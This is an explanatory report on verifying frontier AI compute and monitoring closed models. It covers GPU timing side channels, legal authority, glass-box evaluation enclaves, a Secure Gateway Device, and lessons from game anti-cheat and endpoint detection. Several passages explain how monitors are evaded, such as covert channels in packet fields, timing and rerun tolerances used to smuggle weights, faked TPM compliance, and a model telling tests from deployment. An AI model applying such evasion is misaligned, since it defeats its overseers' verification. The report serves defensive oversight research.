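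Timing can reveal somewhat more. *PAGE404* (2026) showed that a customer on one partition of a GPU could infer things about the work of a customer on another. On the NVIDIA system it examined, which joins a GPU closely to a main processor, even a customer with no GPU job could leak information about work on the processor. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) found a leak between customers with separate GPUs, because both GPUs used the same memory on the host. Both methods detect patterns of activity without reading the other customer's data, so they are useful for spying on what kind of program someone runs but not for applying a probe.

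Some timing checks require cooperation. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes one in which a verifier sends a GPU random challenges that the GPU can answer quickly only if certain data are in its own memory. A late answer suggests that the data were elsewhere. Because the machine has to take part, the check could supplement a developer's declaration but not replace it.

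Baker and colleagues think states could eventually combine several such methods, but they caution that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

### Who may legally collect the data

An outsider who reads a company's GPU memory without permission would probably commit a crime in most countries with large data centres. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits obtaining information from a computer without authorisation, and Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has a similar ban. Neither law has a general exception for AI safety work. Since 2022, American prosecutors have had a policy of not charging good-faith security research, but it concerns finding and fixing security flaws, so weeks of secret monitoring would be hard to justify under it. The policy also wouldn't stop the company from suing, and the company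 could include a claim for theft of trade secrets. Users might object under privacy law because the activations come from their conversations.

Governments have more legal freedom. The American statute exempts lawfully authorised investigations and intelligence work by American agencies, and British agencies can seek warrants to interfere with equipment. These powers come from domestic law, so an agency that broke into a data centre abroad would normally still violate the host country's law. The European Commission can request access under the AI Act, but that power only lets it require things of the provider through set procedures and doesn't authorise it to collect data in secret.

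Baker and colleagues include national intelligence among their six approaches to verification. They say a state may be able to use it without anyone else's agreement, but that it is more adversarial than the alternatives and harder for third parties to verify. An agency that found something alarming might have to reveal its source to convince anyone else.

A cloud operator owns the machines, and its staff may lawfully work on them. Unless the machines use confidential computing, staff can read GPU memory directly. But the operator's contract with the developer will normally restrict access to customer data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes personal data for a customer may generally do so only on the customer's instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. American law also limits what providers may disclose about the contents of their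 customers' communications.

A legislature could require operators to supply certain readings to a regulator. The regulator would then not have to break in or go through the developer, but it would need the operator's cooperation. The developer could respond by turning on confidential computing, which would leave the operator with little to hand over except power use and timing. The law would need to specify whether developers may do that and, if so, what they must export instead. Banning confidential computing would be a mistake because it would expose the weights to everyone else with access to the host.

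### What hardware studies can and cannot show

A successful attack shows that a particular machine, running particular software, leaked particular data, but not how long the leak will last. Security researchers usually report flaws to the manufacturer before publishing, as Gu and colleagues did, which means that many published methods are already becoming useless. Researchers can also prove their point with a single success, while an overseer would need a method that keeps working for months, on thousands of GPUs, through software updates and new models.

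The studies are weaker evidence about what is impossible, because intelligence agencies don't publish their best methods and a state with physical control of a data centre could try things that no university would risk on expensive hardware. Nobody has publicly monitored a frontier model this way, which is a good reason not to plan on it but doesn't prove that it's impossible.

An overseer who could read GPU memory perfectly would still have most of the work left to do. These researchers measured success by whether they recovered the correct bytes, image or model family. None of them fitted a probe to the data they collected or tested whether the data revealed anything about a model's intentions. For a closed model, an overseer would probably still need the developer's help to do that.

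## Engineering proposals for parties that do not trust each other

An overseer who can't read a closed model's internals from outside needs the developer to allow an instrument inside. The developer might feed the instrument false data, and the overseer might use it to steal the weights, so several groups have designed instruments that aim to prevent both. Two of these designs appeared in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. One gives an evaluator a controlled view of a model's internals during a test, and the other records everything that enters or leaves a data centre.

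### Glass-box evaluation

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* starts from the deadlock between evaluators, who want a model's internals so that they can find problems such as dangerous knowledge the developer only partly removed, and developers, who want to protect their trade secrets. The paper proposes a "de facto glass-box" with three parts:

- Confidential computing keeps the weights in protected memory and lets each side check which software is running.
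- A standard interface, the Evaluation Instrumentation Interface, gives the evaluator analytical signals but not the raw weights.
- A controlled exit limits what the evaluator can take away, because activations and gradients could reveal some of the weights.

The paper also describes three ways to set up such a facility. They differ in whom each side has to trust, so a developer that rejects one might accept another.

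A closely related white paper by Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, gives a better idea of what the signals would be. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes how an evaluator could record activations, alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes, follow which specialised sub-networks handle each token, and obtain gradients for the input. The general case for this kind of secure access goes back at least to *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025).

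The ICML paper describes confidential computing as ready for production use. The interface exists only as a detailed design, and the paper recommends building and testing it in a small pilot facility.

Pour Demain tested one piece of such a proposal by running GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, on eight protected GPUs and recording its activations with vllm-lens, a free software library from Britain's AISI. Confidential computing slowed the model by 33% with the library attached, compared with 7% in normal operation. The slowdown was larger with the library because it has to interrupt the GPU at each layer, which means sending far more commands over the encrypted link.

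That 33% leaves out most of the time added by recording activations. McCann-Sayles and Verma also give timings that appear to come from a smaller model. An ordinary run took 0.445 seconds, a run with the library attached took 1.567 seconds, and a run with both the library and confidential computing took 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long as the ordinary run. That delay would be acceptable for an auditor testing a few thousand conversations, but a developer could hardly run its whole service this way. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest interrupting the GPU only at the layers the auditor wants to see, which should reduce the delay.

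McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform, so they have an interest in the result. The trial shows that the software works on a very large model. It did not test security, because GLM-5.1's weights are public and nobody tried to steal or falsify anything.

### Trials with real secrets

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and Britain's AISI to run the first trial of a shared enclave. The trial involved no confidential material, only GPT-2, an old public model, and a public set of biology questions. The evaluation took less than two hours, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025).

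Google DeepMind's 2026 pilot involved secrets on both sides. The evaluation institute AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with prompts that no model had processed before, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI's staff then decrypted and judged the replies. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

Each side in the pilot wanted to keep parts of its software secret, but each also needed to know that the other's hidden code wouldn't copy its data out of the enclave. Trask and colleagues propose limiting hidden code to an approved list of operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, none of which can send data anywhere.

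Google couldn't rewrite all of Gemini's software this way, so some of it ran without inspection, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's own services also signed and verified the report of which software was running. The evaluators therefore had to trust Google more than the design intended, and Trask and colleagues list fixing both problems as future work. They found that legal agreements and code review now delay such tests more than computing power does. Their pilot used a single GPU, and larger models would need many, with encrypted connections between them.

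No published pilot appears to have recorded activations inside an enclave while also protecting a model that is actually secret. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes the broader gap between the secure auditing facilities that are possible and those that exist.

### The Secure Gateway Device

Cankaya and colleagues designed their device for a harder setting, in which rival states have agreed to limit AI and suspect each other of cheating. It should let an overseer find out whether a data centre has sent out the results of work that its owner didn't declare. It works as follows:

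1. All traffic passes one point. Guards and sensors make sure that the data centre has no other connection to the outside. The device sits just inside the place where the centre decrypts incoming traffic, so it can read the contents.
2. The device rewrites the free fields. Every packet of data carries some values that the sender can choose, such as a port number. Someone who chooses between ports 5000 and 5001 can send one hidden bit per connection, or about 10 MB a day at 1,000 connections per second. The device replaces these values with random ones and keeps a table so that replies still arrive. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, because their timing could carry a message too.
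3. The device hashes the contents. It computes one hash for each group of packets and sends the overseer only the hashes. The developer keeps the full data.
4. The overseer challenges a sample. Days or months later, it picks some hashes at random.
5. A trusted facility replays the data. The developer sends in the records behind the chosen hashes, and the facility reruns the declared work and checks that it leads to the same hashes.

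Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. The model writes two replies, one of 120 tokens and one of 70. The first hash covers the whole first reply and 30 tokens of the second, and the next hash covers the other 40. An overseer that challenges the first hash will need both prompts and both replies in the facility.

If the data centre had sent out the results of a secret computation, no declared work would reproduce the hash. The device makes it hard to get such results out, but it doesn't stop anyone from running the computation.

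### Why the design needs no shared chip

The obvious design for such a gateway relies on a processor that both sides trust, which is very hard to build. Cankaya explains why in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the distribution of impurities in its silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

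The gateway uses passive optical splitters instead. In the simplest type, a manufacturer fuses the glass cores of two or more fibres, so light entering through one leaves through several. A splitter contains no electronics, so both sides can check it under a microscope.

The overseer's processor computes the hashes and sends them down a fibre. A splitter gives the developer a copy, which the developer compares with hashes it computes from its own records. If they don't match, the overseer's processor may be sending stolen data.

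The overseer could still hide a message in the timing or wavelength of the light. The signal therefore passes through the developer's equipment, which converts it to electricity and then back to light with new timing. The developer could use this equipment to change the hashes, so a second splitter placed after it sends a copy of the signal back to the overseer's processor for comparison. Each side uses its own chips throughout and monitors what the other side's chips send.

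The random values in step 2 need similar care, because a party that chose them alone could use them to send messages. Each side picks a number and commits to it before either reveals anything. The device then combines the two numbers bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the developer picks 1011 and the overseer picks 0110, the result is 1101. Neither can control the result, because each chose without knowing the other's number.

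### The facility that replays the data

Cankaya and colleagues leave the rerun facility to others and cite Tlaie Boria's white paper for one version, so the gateway and the glass box could work together. Baker and colleagues suggest a small cluster of computers that the overseer supplies and secures. The developer would control everything that leaves it, including people.

Cankaya would put the facility inside the developer's own building to keep confidential data on site. It would contain at least three small clusters with different hardware and software, one trusted by the developer, one by the overseer and one by a third party. All three would receive the same records and rerun the same work, and no result would leave the room unless their results match. Within each cluster, a fast but untrusted chip would do the heavy computing without receiving the developer's claimed answer, so a sabotaged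 chip couldn't simply repeat it. A small, simple device would then compare the two answers.

One precedent from arms control is CIVET, a system that analyses radiation measurements from a nuclear warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passes, which protects the secrets of its design. Rerunning a language model is far more complicated than this analysis. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order".

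### From recorded traffic to activations

The gateway records traffic, not activations, but its hashes would provide evidence that a conversation took place, because the developer can't later invent a conversation that matches them. A rerun alone doesn't provide this evidence.

The facility would also recompute the activations when it reran the model. Cankaya wants the facility to be able to run any program both sides agree on. This could presumably include a probe, and the overseer would learn the probe's reading without taking any activations away. Cankaya also suggests that the developer could record a compressed version of some activations during the original run, for the facility to check. Nobody has tested a probe in such a set-up.

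To capture activations directly, the overseer would need taps on the links between servers. Cankaya and colleagues leave these to later work. Cankaya's working paper explains that the links inside a cluster carry far more data, that any delay there slows the model, and that activations mean little without a record of the corresponding tokens. It isn't yet clear whether splitters will work reliably at these speeds, and the engineering company Amodo Design is investigating this. A network tap would also miss any activations that never leave a chip.

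Monitoring individual chips would be harder still. Baker and colleagues think the strongest taps would need redesigned hardware next to the chip. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about FlexHEG, an approach that puts a secure processor beside each AI chip. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work, and its enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that the device could run evaluations and reveal only the result to either side.

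In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. In 2026 David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the technical tools for verification still weren't ready to deploy. David is a self-described non-expert, but this judgement agrees with what the engineers write about their own designs.

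### Layers of verification

No single device would be enough to verify an international agreement. Baker and colleagues divide the job into four tasks: confirming that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, confirming that those models have the required properties, accounting for all computing in known data centres, and confirming that nobody has a hidden data centre. Glass-box evaluation serves the second task and the gateway collects evidence for the first and third, but neither helps detect hidden data centres.

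One proposal has six layers of verification: security features in AI chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own, so a flaw in one would not undermine the others.

Glass-box evaluation depends on the first layer, where Scher and Thiergart see the most severe security problems. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's protection technology. Manufacturers often can't repair a flaw in a finished chip, and replacing four million H100s would cost about $120 billion. They also doubt that current enclaves would withstand a well-resourced state. A glass box therefore looks better suited to an evaluator testing a company's model than to the United States and China inspecting each other. The gateway requires much less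 trust in chips, but it needs guards around the building.

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for devices that don't exist yet. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in.

| Design | What the developer must allow | What the overseer must trust | What it observes | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double-blind test | Its model runs in a shared enclave | Chip makers, the cloud company and some unseen code | Replies to secret prompts | Pilots with a real Gemini model |
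| Glass-box evaluation | The same, with tools that read internals | Chip makers and the shared software | Activations and other chosen signals | Partial prototype on a public model |
| Secure Gateway Device | A device on every outside link, and guards | Its own processor, the splitters and the guards | Hashes of all traffic | Design and a small simulation |
| Taps inside the cluster | Devices on links between servers | Much the same as for the gateway | Data passing between servers, including some activations | Early engineering studies |
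| Device beside each chip (FlexHEG) | A sealed processor next to every chip | The device and its seal | The chip's memory and connections | Proposal |
| Trusted rerun facility | Sampled records and the weights go in | Its own computers in the facility | An agreed verdict | Design, with simpler precedents in arms control |

### Cost, leaks and hidden computers

Cankaya and colleagues calculated that the hard drives needed to keep a copy of everything a data centre sends out would cost less than 1% as much as the data centre, even in the worst case. For 100,000 GPUs, with every token in its own packet, the developer would have to store about 1,260 petabytes a year, on drives costing about €22.5 million. The overseer's hashes would fill another 200 petabytes. Packing tokens more efficiently could cut both amounts by orders of magnitude. The estimate doesn't cover guards, inspectors or the rerun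 facility, which could easily cost more than the drives. Cankaya thinks governments and companies will probably accept the whole system only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

Developers might also fear that the hashes could reveal their users' conversations. A hash can't be reversed, but an overseer can guess a text, hash it and check for a match. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the overseer could try all 200,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an overseer with one fast chip could guess meaningful sequences of up to about seven tokens within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time, or hashing many packets together.

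Stopping a developer from hiding data in the model's replies is harder. A rerun has to tolerate small differences from the original output, which leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. In a cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

In reply, Cankaya and colleagues point to recent work on making reruns match exactly. A developer would have to log details such as its software versions and how it grouped users' requests. This looks feasible, but until it works at scale, the gateway has a large security gap. Their design also doesn't limit hidden messages going into the data centre, a problem they leave to future research.

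A developer could avoid all of these devices by using computers that the overseer doesn't know about. Baker and colleagues propose tracking random samples of AI chips from the factory until their destruction. Scher and Thiergart also prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips, while a cheater could spread one training run over many small sites. Whistleblowers and intelligence agencies might find what the tracking missed. All of this would take time to set up, and chips sold before tracking began would be hard to find.

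A hash mismatch can also lead to a false accusation, since the cause may be cheating, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or an error in the checking software. The agreement will soon collapse if the overseer treats every mismatch as a violation, but accepting every excuse would make it safe to cheat. Cankaya wants both sides to measure how often innocent faults occur and to agree in advance how an investigation would proceed. The working paper leaves open what the investigation should involve, which is partly a political question.

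### Testing a design on paper

A design study can identify every part that each side has to trust, and estimate what the system would cost and how much data could leak. This can expose a flaw before anyone spends money on hardware. For example, Cankaya and colleagues realised that a developer who controls thousands of connections could hide a message in the order of their packets, even if the timing were perfectly regular, so they added a fixed order to the design.

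A study can't show that a capable attacker would fail, because it covers only the attacks its authors thought of. Cankaya points out that a state could build a copy of the whole system, practise attacks on it in secret, and use only those that worked reliably. A design on paper also can't show whether a developer would agree to the device.

The gateway is far from ready for such an opponent. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second. Other researchers have built devices that clean up packets at full speed, so speed probably isn't the main obstacle. Cankaya and colleagues think a few engineers could build a demonstration in a few months, with one server to monitor, one gateway and one server for the reruns. Specialists in computer and physical security would then have to try to break it.

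## Field experience: anti-cheat software in games

Nobody has yet seriously tried to break the gateway or the glass box, but people have been attacking anti-cheat software for more than twenty years. Game companies use it to catch players who run extra programs to gain an unfair advantage. Much of it runs on the player's own computer, so the person it monitors owns the machine. The University of Birmingham's *Windows kernel defenses aren't enough to stop a lucrative game cheating market* contrasts this with antivirus software, whose user wants it to work. A player who cheats is the attacker and will help defeat the software.

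### Kernels and privilege levels

The kernel is the core of an operating system, which allocates memory and processor time and controls access to devices. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where each has its own memory and needs permission to read another program's. Drivers, the programs that operate devices such as graphics cards, usually run in kernel mode, which has far fewer restrictions. All kernel code shares one memory space, so one driver can overwrite another's data, and a fault in one can crash the whole computer.

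A monitor in user mode gets most of its information about the rest of the machine from the kernel. If someone has altered the kernel, that information may be false, and the monitor has little to check it against. Moving the monitor into the kernel helps, but other kernel code has the same privileges and can interfere with it. Software that starts before the operating system can have more control than the kernel, and the monitor may be unable to detect a separate device at all. In general, a monitor is reliable only if nothing with equal or greater control is interfering with it.

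### Vanguard and the start-up problem

Early anti-cheat systems ran inside the game and looked for altered files and unfamiliar code, while game companies' servers rejected impossible moves. Cheat developers then moved their cheats into the kernel, and game companies followed with kernel drivers of their own. Koskinas, who directs anti-cheat work at Riot Games, tells this history from the company's side in *How You Can Win Games and Reclaim Taskbar Space*.

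Riot's system, Vanguard, originally loaded its driver whenever the computer started, because a driver that started with the game could have missed a cheat that had already changed the kernel and removed its traces. Vanguard kept a list of drivers with known security flaws and shut itself down if one of them loaded. If Vanguard was still running when the game started, Riot knew that none of the listed drivers had loaded since the computer started.

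In June 2026 Riot began letting some players run Vanguard only while they play. This mode requires a recent version of Windows 11 that keeps a record of every driver loaded since the computer started. A separate security chip called a TPM protects the record, which works roughly like this:

new record = hash(old record, new driver)

Each value depends on all the earlier ones, so a cheater can add to the record but can't remove a driver from it. Vanguard can check the record later, much as a customer checks a GPU's attestation report. Riot reports that about 35% of its players already had the necessary settings switched on, and only about 3% had computers that couldn't support them.

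Some cheating has moved to separate hardware, which can cost up to $6,000. Riot has responded by requiring some high-ranked players to use a hardware feature that limits which parts of memory attached devices can read. Koskinas reports that kernel cheats remain the most popular because the alternatives usually require extra equipment.

### Battlefield 6 and the faked security chip

Electronic Arts (EA) released Battlefield 6 in October 2025 and required PC players to turn on Secure Boot, which verifies the software that starts Windows. During the public test in August, AntiCheatWard, in *[UPDATE] Battlefield 6 Update*, wrote for EA's anti-cheat team that the team could trust certain signals only when Secure Boot was on, but that the feature was not a "silver bullet".

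EA publishes an estimate of the share of matches harmed by at least one cheater. The estimate counts both confirmed and suspected cheaters, according to EA's *Battlefield 6* (2026) metrics for January. The table gives the figures EA first published, except for December, where it gives EA's revised figure, which is down from 3.09%.

| Date | Matches affected | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| Week after launch, October 2025 | About 2% | Secure Boot required from the start |
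| 31 December 2025 | 2.28% | |
| 31 January 2026 | 3.60% | EA got better at detecting inconspicuous cheats |
| 11 May | 5.61% | Day before EA turned on new detection features |
| 19 May | 3.14% | A week after the new features |
| End of May | 5.09% | Cheat developers had switched methods |
| End of June | 6.59% | EA was warning players of stricter checks |
| 25 August | 2.89% | EA had changed how it calculates the figure |
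| End of September | 3.41% | Stricter checks in force |

The features introduced in May worked for about a week. Most cheat developers then turned to faking compliance with the game's TPM requirement. EA already knew this was possible but had tolerated it because faults in some motherboards made honest players' computers fail the check. Overseers who rerun a model face a similar choice when they set a tolerance for harmless differences in hardware.

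On 28 August, EA announced that it would strictly enforce the TPM requirement. It said that 98.76% of players already complied and that most of the rest were faking compliance or had some connection to cheating or bots. Enforcement probably doesn't explain the August improvement. *Battlefield 6's August Match Infection Rate Fell to 2.89%* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the rate reached its low for the month three days before the announcement and had risen to 3.24% by the end of the month.

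It is hard to tell from these figures whether cheating rose or fell. EA attributed part of January's increase to better detection of six cheats designed to avoid attention. It later changed the calculation because it found that complaints about highly skilled but honest players had been inflating the estimate, and that one account had reported almost everyone it played against.

Counts of bans are even less informative, because an increase could come from better detection or from more cheating. *Apex Legends' Javelin Anti-Cheat Bans 51% More Cheaters and Speeds Up Enforcement* (Kicevski, 2026), for example, reports a company figure that compares bans under EA's system in Apex Legends with bans under the one it replaced.

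Riot reports that cheaters affect about 0.7% of ranked PC matches in its games League of Legends and Valorant. This figure appears to count only cheaters Riot caught, so it doesn't prove that Vanguard works better than EA's system.

### Stronger defences and the price of cheats

The best independent evidence comes from Collins, Poulopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Anti-Cheat*. They ran 14 tests on 11 popular shooting games, using their own programs to imitate basic techniques that cheats use, and recorded whether each game blocked the attempt, crashed or banned the player. They then ranked the games by strength of defence and compared the ranking with the market for cheats.

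The market for game cheats was easy to find. An estimate based on traffic to 80 websites and typical online sales rates put the number of buyers at 30,000 to 174,000 a month, with sales worth $12.8 million to $73.2 million a year. These figures may be low, because payment records from a court case showed that one seller had sold 5,848 cheats for a single game in 19 months, while the same method would have predicted at most 3,699.

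Cheats cost more for games with stronger defences (correlation 0.948, where 1 is a perfect match). A game's popularity had almost no relation to the price of its cheats. For 37 days, the researchers also tracked the status pages where sellers tell customers whether a cheat currently works. Cheats worked less of the time in games with stronger defences (correlation −0.765).

| Game | Where the anti-cheat ran | Strength rank out of 11 | Average time cheats worked |
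|---|---|---|---|
| Valorant | Kernel, from start-up | 1 | 50% |
| Fortnite | Kernel | 2 | 69.8% |
| Battlefield 2042 | Kernel | 3 | 87.7% |
| Overwatch 2 | User mode | 6 | 73.8% |
| Call of Duty: Warzone | Kernel | 8 | 72.4% |
| Counter-Strike 2 | User mode | Joint 9 | 86.2% |
| Battlefield 1 | Almost no checks on the player's machine | 11 | 98.0% |

Kernel access alone doesn't make a defence strong. Warzone's system ran in the kernel but caught none of the tests aimed at the kernel, while Overwatch 2's ran in user mode and did better, partly because its penalties were more severe. None of the defences ended cheating. Every game had cheats on sale, and all but one had at least one tracked cheat that worked throughout the 37 days.

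The sample of 11 games is small, and correlations can't prove that better defences caused the higher prices. One event does suggest a direct effect, since half the cheats the researchers were tracking for The Finals stopped working within a day of a game update. But sellers write the status pages and have an interest in claiming that their products work. Collins and colleagues also left out cheating with special hardware and detection on the company's servers, so their ranking doesn't measure a game's whole defence.

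### What players give up

In 2024, Dorner and Klausner, in *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit*, compared four kernel-level systems with rootkits, malicious programs that hide deep inside a computer. They gave one point for each of seven traits:

- evading security software
- disguising its own code
- starting with or before the operating system
- allowing remote control
- sending information out
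- manipulating network traffic
- being hard to remove

Dorner and Klausner classed a system as rootkit-like if it scored at least four points. They relied on technical analyses by security researchers and cheat developers, and gave a point only when the evidence was clear. Vanguard and FACEIT Anti-Cheat met the threshold, while BattlEye and Easy Anti-Cheat did not.

The score measures how much the software could harm a player's privacy and computer if its maker or an attacker misused it, so a high score doesn't show that anyone has. Several of the traits also help a monitor resist cheaters. For example, a disguised program is harder for cheaters to reverse-engineer, but also harder for outsiders to inspect. *A Systematic Review of Technical Defenses Against Software-Based Cheating* (2025) describes the same tension between privacy and how much a monitor can observe. Vanguard's new mode reduces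 this tension slightly because the driver no longer runs all day on computers that qualify.

A flaw in the monitor's kernel driver may give an attacker control of the whole machine. Slides from a talk at the security conference Black Hat include a reminder to developers that "anti-cheats are software too" and list the driver from the game Genshin Impact as an example. Kernel software can also cause trouble without an attacker. In August 2026, EA traced a rise in crashes to a conflict between its anti-cheat, a test version of Windows and the low-level code in some processors.

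Stricter requirements also shut out honest players. A few weeks after *Battlefield 6* came out, EA community manager EA_Leeuw said 1.5% of the game's PC players couldn't turn on Secure Boot. PC Gamer reported that when Riot brought Vanguard to *League of Legends* in 2024, it told a player who faced buying a new computer that Windows 11 users had to have a TPM. EA also blocks some tools that disabled players may rely on, although it allows several adaptive controllers.

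### Checks on the company's own servers

A game company can avoid many of these problems by examining play on its own servers. *Identify As A Human Does* (2024) proposes such a system and points out that the server records every player's final actions. A cheater may be able to deceive software on their own computer, but to benefit they have to play better than others, and the server records that play.

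Servers can also withhold information, such as an opponent's position, so that no program on the player's machine can reveal it. Koskinas explains that this works well in League of Legends, but a fast shooter like Valorant has to send some positions slightly early. Checking every move on the server adds delay and cost, so many games still rely on the player's machine to some extent.

Behavioural analysis works best against blatant cheating. Riot's version mostly catches players whose results are far beyond human ability, and some cheats now imitate human play to avoid detection. *XGuardian* (2026) reports that existing detectors can't explain their decisions well and often perform poorly on games other than the one they were built for.

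The closest equivalent in AI oversight to judging players by their behaviour is black-box testing, but the approach suits games better than AI. A cheat that never affects a match does no harm, so a game company can wait until the cheating is visible in play. An overseer may need to find a dangerous tendency before the model acts on it, which is harder if the model can distinguish tests from real use.

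### Refusing service

The company also owns the servers that players want to use, so it can turn away anyone who rejects the monitor. Collins and colleagues found that cheating is legal in most countries, with South Korea and China the main exceptions, but breaks most games' terms of service, so the company can ban players who cheat. Many companies also record hardware serial numbers so that a banned player can't return just by opening a new account. By EA's count, the share of players using Secure Boot rose from 62.5% to 92.5% during Battlefield 6's public test, which suggests that most people will change their computer's settings to keep playing.

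Anti-cheat software is a form of cooperative access because players install the monitor as their contract requires, even though some try to deceive it. An overseer who wants an AI developer to accept monitoring needs similar power to require it. A regulator might be able to bar a model from its market, and a large customer could make monitoring a condition of purchase. Britain's AISI had no such power when it lost access to Mythos 5.1.

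An overseer would also have more to lose by using this power. A game company can ban one player among millions and lose almost nothing, but a government that blocked a leading AI model would cut off every business and person in the country that used it. The developer would know this and might doubt that the government would go through with it.

### Players and AI developers

An AI developer would be a much stronger opponent than most cheaters. Players usually run an ordinary copy of Windows on hardware that other companies designed, and a cheat made for sale has to work on thousands of such machines. Anti-cheat software can also run in the kernel because Microsoft has signed it, which Microsoft normally doesn't do for cheats. A developer with its own data centre can change the operating system, drivers and firmware, and its deception only has to work on its own machines. If a developer rents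 its machines instead, the cloud company controls some of these layers, which could help an overseer.

Higher costs would also deter an AI developer less than they would deter people who cheat in games. Collins and colleagues found cheats on sale for about $10 to $240 a month. Doubling the price might put off many teenagers, but it would make little difference to a developer that could earn tens of millions of euros from an earlier release.

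Game companies can also learn from the public market for cheats. *Battlefield 6 Javelin Anti-Cheat Blocked 439,945 Cheat Attempts in September* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that EA was tracking 111 cheat programs, devices, sellers and related communities at the end of that month. EA says it often delays bans and issues them in waves so that cheat developers can't easily work out what it detected, although this gives cheaters more time to spoil matches. An AI developer that falsified its model's activations, by contrast, would have no reason to advertise the method, and an overseer might never see a second case to learn from.

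Riot has begun to face cheats that only their makers use, because AI coding tools now let people write their own. It responds by looking for the ways cheats get into the kernel instead of trying to recognise each cheat. That is probably the better approach for an overseer too, but Riot can learn what normal looks like from millions of ordinary computers, while an overseer would have only a few data centres, each set up differently.

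The small number of AI developers also has advantages. An overseer with legal authority could send inspectors to every large data centre, whereas a game company cannot visit its players' homes. A developer could also lose customers, staff and its reputation, while a banned player may lose only an account.

Anti-cheat software has run for years on millions of machines against people determined to defeat it, and no proposed AI monitor has been tested this way. This record is strong evidence that such a monitor can make deception harder and less reliable, but only with constant maintenance. It can't show how much cheating goes unnoticed, because the companies' figures include only cheaters they have caught or have some reason to suspect. Anti-cheat software also has an easier task than an AI monitor. It mostly looks for outside interference with a game whose code the company wrote, and no game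 company has had to judge from the numbers in a computer's memory whether a program is being honest.

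## Field experience: endpoint detection on company computers

Companies monitor their own computers too, mostly to catch intruders who have stolen a password or tricked an employee into opening a malicious file. The usual tool is endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that runs on every laptop and server and reports to a central service. Unlike a player who cheats, the owner of these machines wants the monitor to work. But the monitor also depends on the maker of the operating system, often Microsoft, to let it see what other programs are doing.

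### How the monitors work

*An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems* (Karantzas and Patsakis, 2021) explains that endpoint detection and response (EDR) products collect events from each computer in a central database and look for connections between them. Suppose an employee opens an attachment, an unfamiliar program starts, and the computer contacts a server it has never used before. Each event could be harmless, but the same sequence on three computers in an hour would be suspicious. Security staff can then search the raw records and cut a computer off from the network.

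Because EDR looks for suspicious behaviour as well as known malicious files, it can catch new kinds of attack, but it also raises many false alarms. Staff usually investigate the most severe alerts first, so they may never get to a low-severity alert caused by a real attack.

### From altering Windows to asking permission

Antivirus companies used to rewrite parts of the Windows kernel so that their own code would run when a program did something like open a file. Microsoft had never supported this. From 2005, 64-bit editions of Windows checked for such changes and shut the computer down if they found any.

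Symantec and McAfee complained that this kept out legitimate security products just as Microsoft was starting to sell its own, and the European Commission raised competition concerns about Windows Vista. In 2006 Microsoft agreed to provide documented interfaces. Security companies could still run their own drivers in the kernel, but they had to get information from Windows in ways Microsoft had approved.

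This arrangement lasted until July 2024, when a faulty update to CrowdStrike's EDR product, Falcon, crashed 8.5 million computers. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, according to *The worst IT catastrophe ever* (Doan and Day, 2024). Many of the machines kept restarting, and the failure disrupted airlines, banks, hospitals and emergency services. Fortune 500 companies alone lost more than $5 billion, according to Geller (2026) in Cybersecurity Dive.

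Microsoft wrote in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the outage was not a Microsoft incident, but customers had still seen Windows fail. In September 2024, Microsoft met security companies and government officials to discuss preventing another such failure. Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes its continuing work with security companies since then.

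The result, the Windows endpoint security platform, became generally available on Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, according to Microsoft's *What's next*. Microsoft's code collects events and passes them to security products that run outside the kernel. These products can block actions as well as observe them. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release products that use the platform by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike, ESET, SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI plan to follow in the first half of 2027, and Microsoft expects a preview version of its own Defender in the first quarter of that year.

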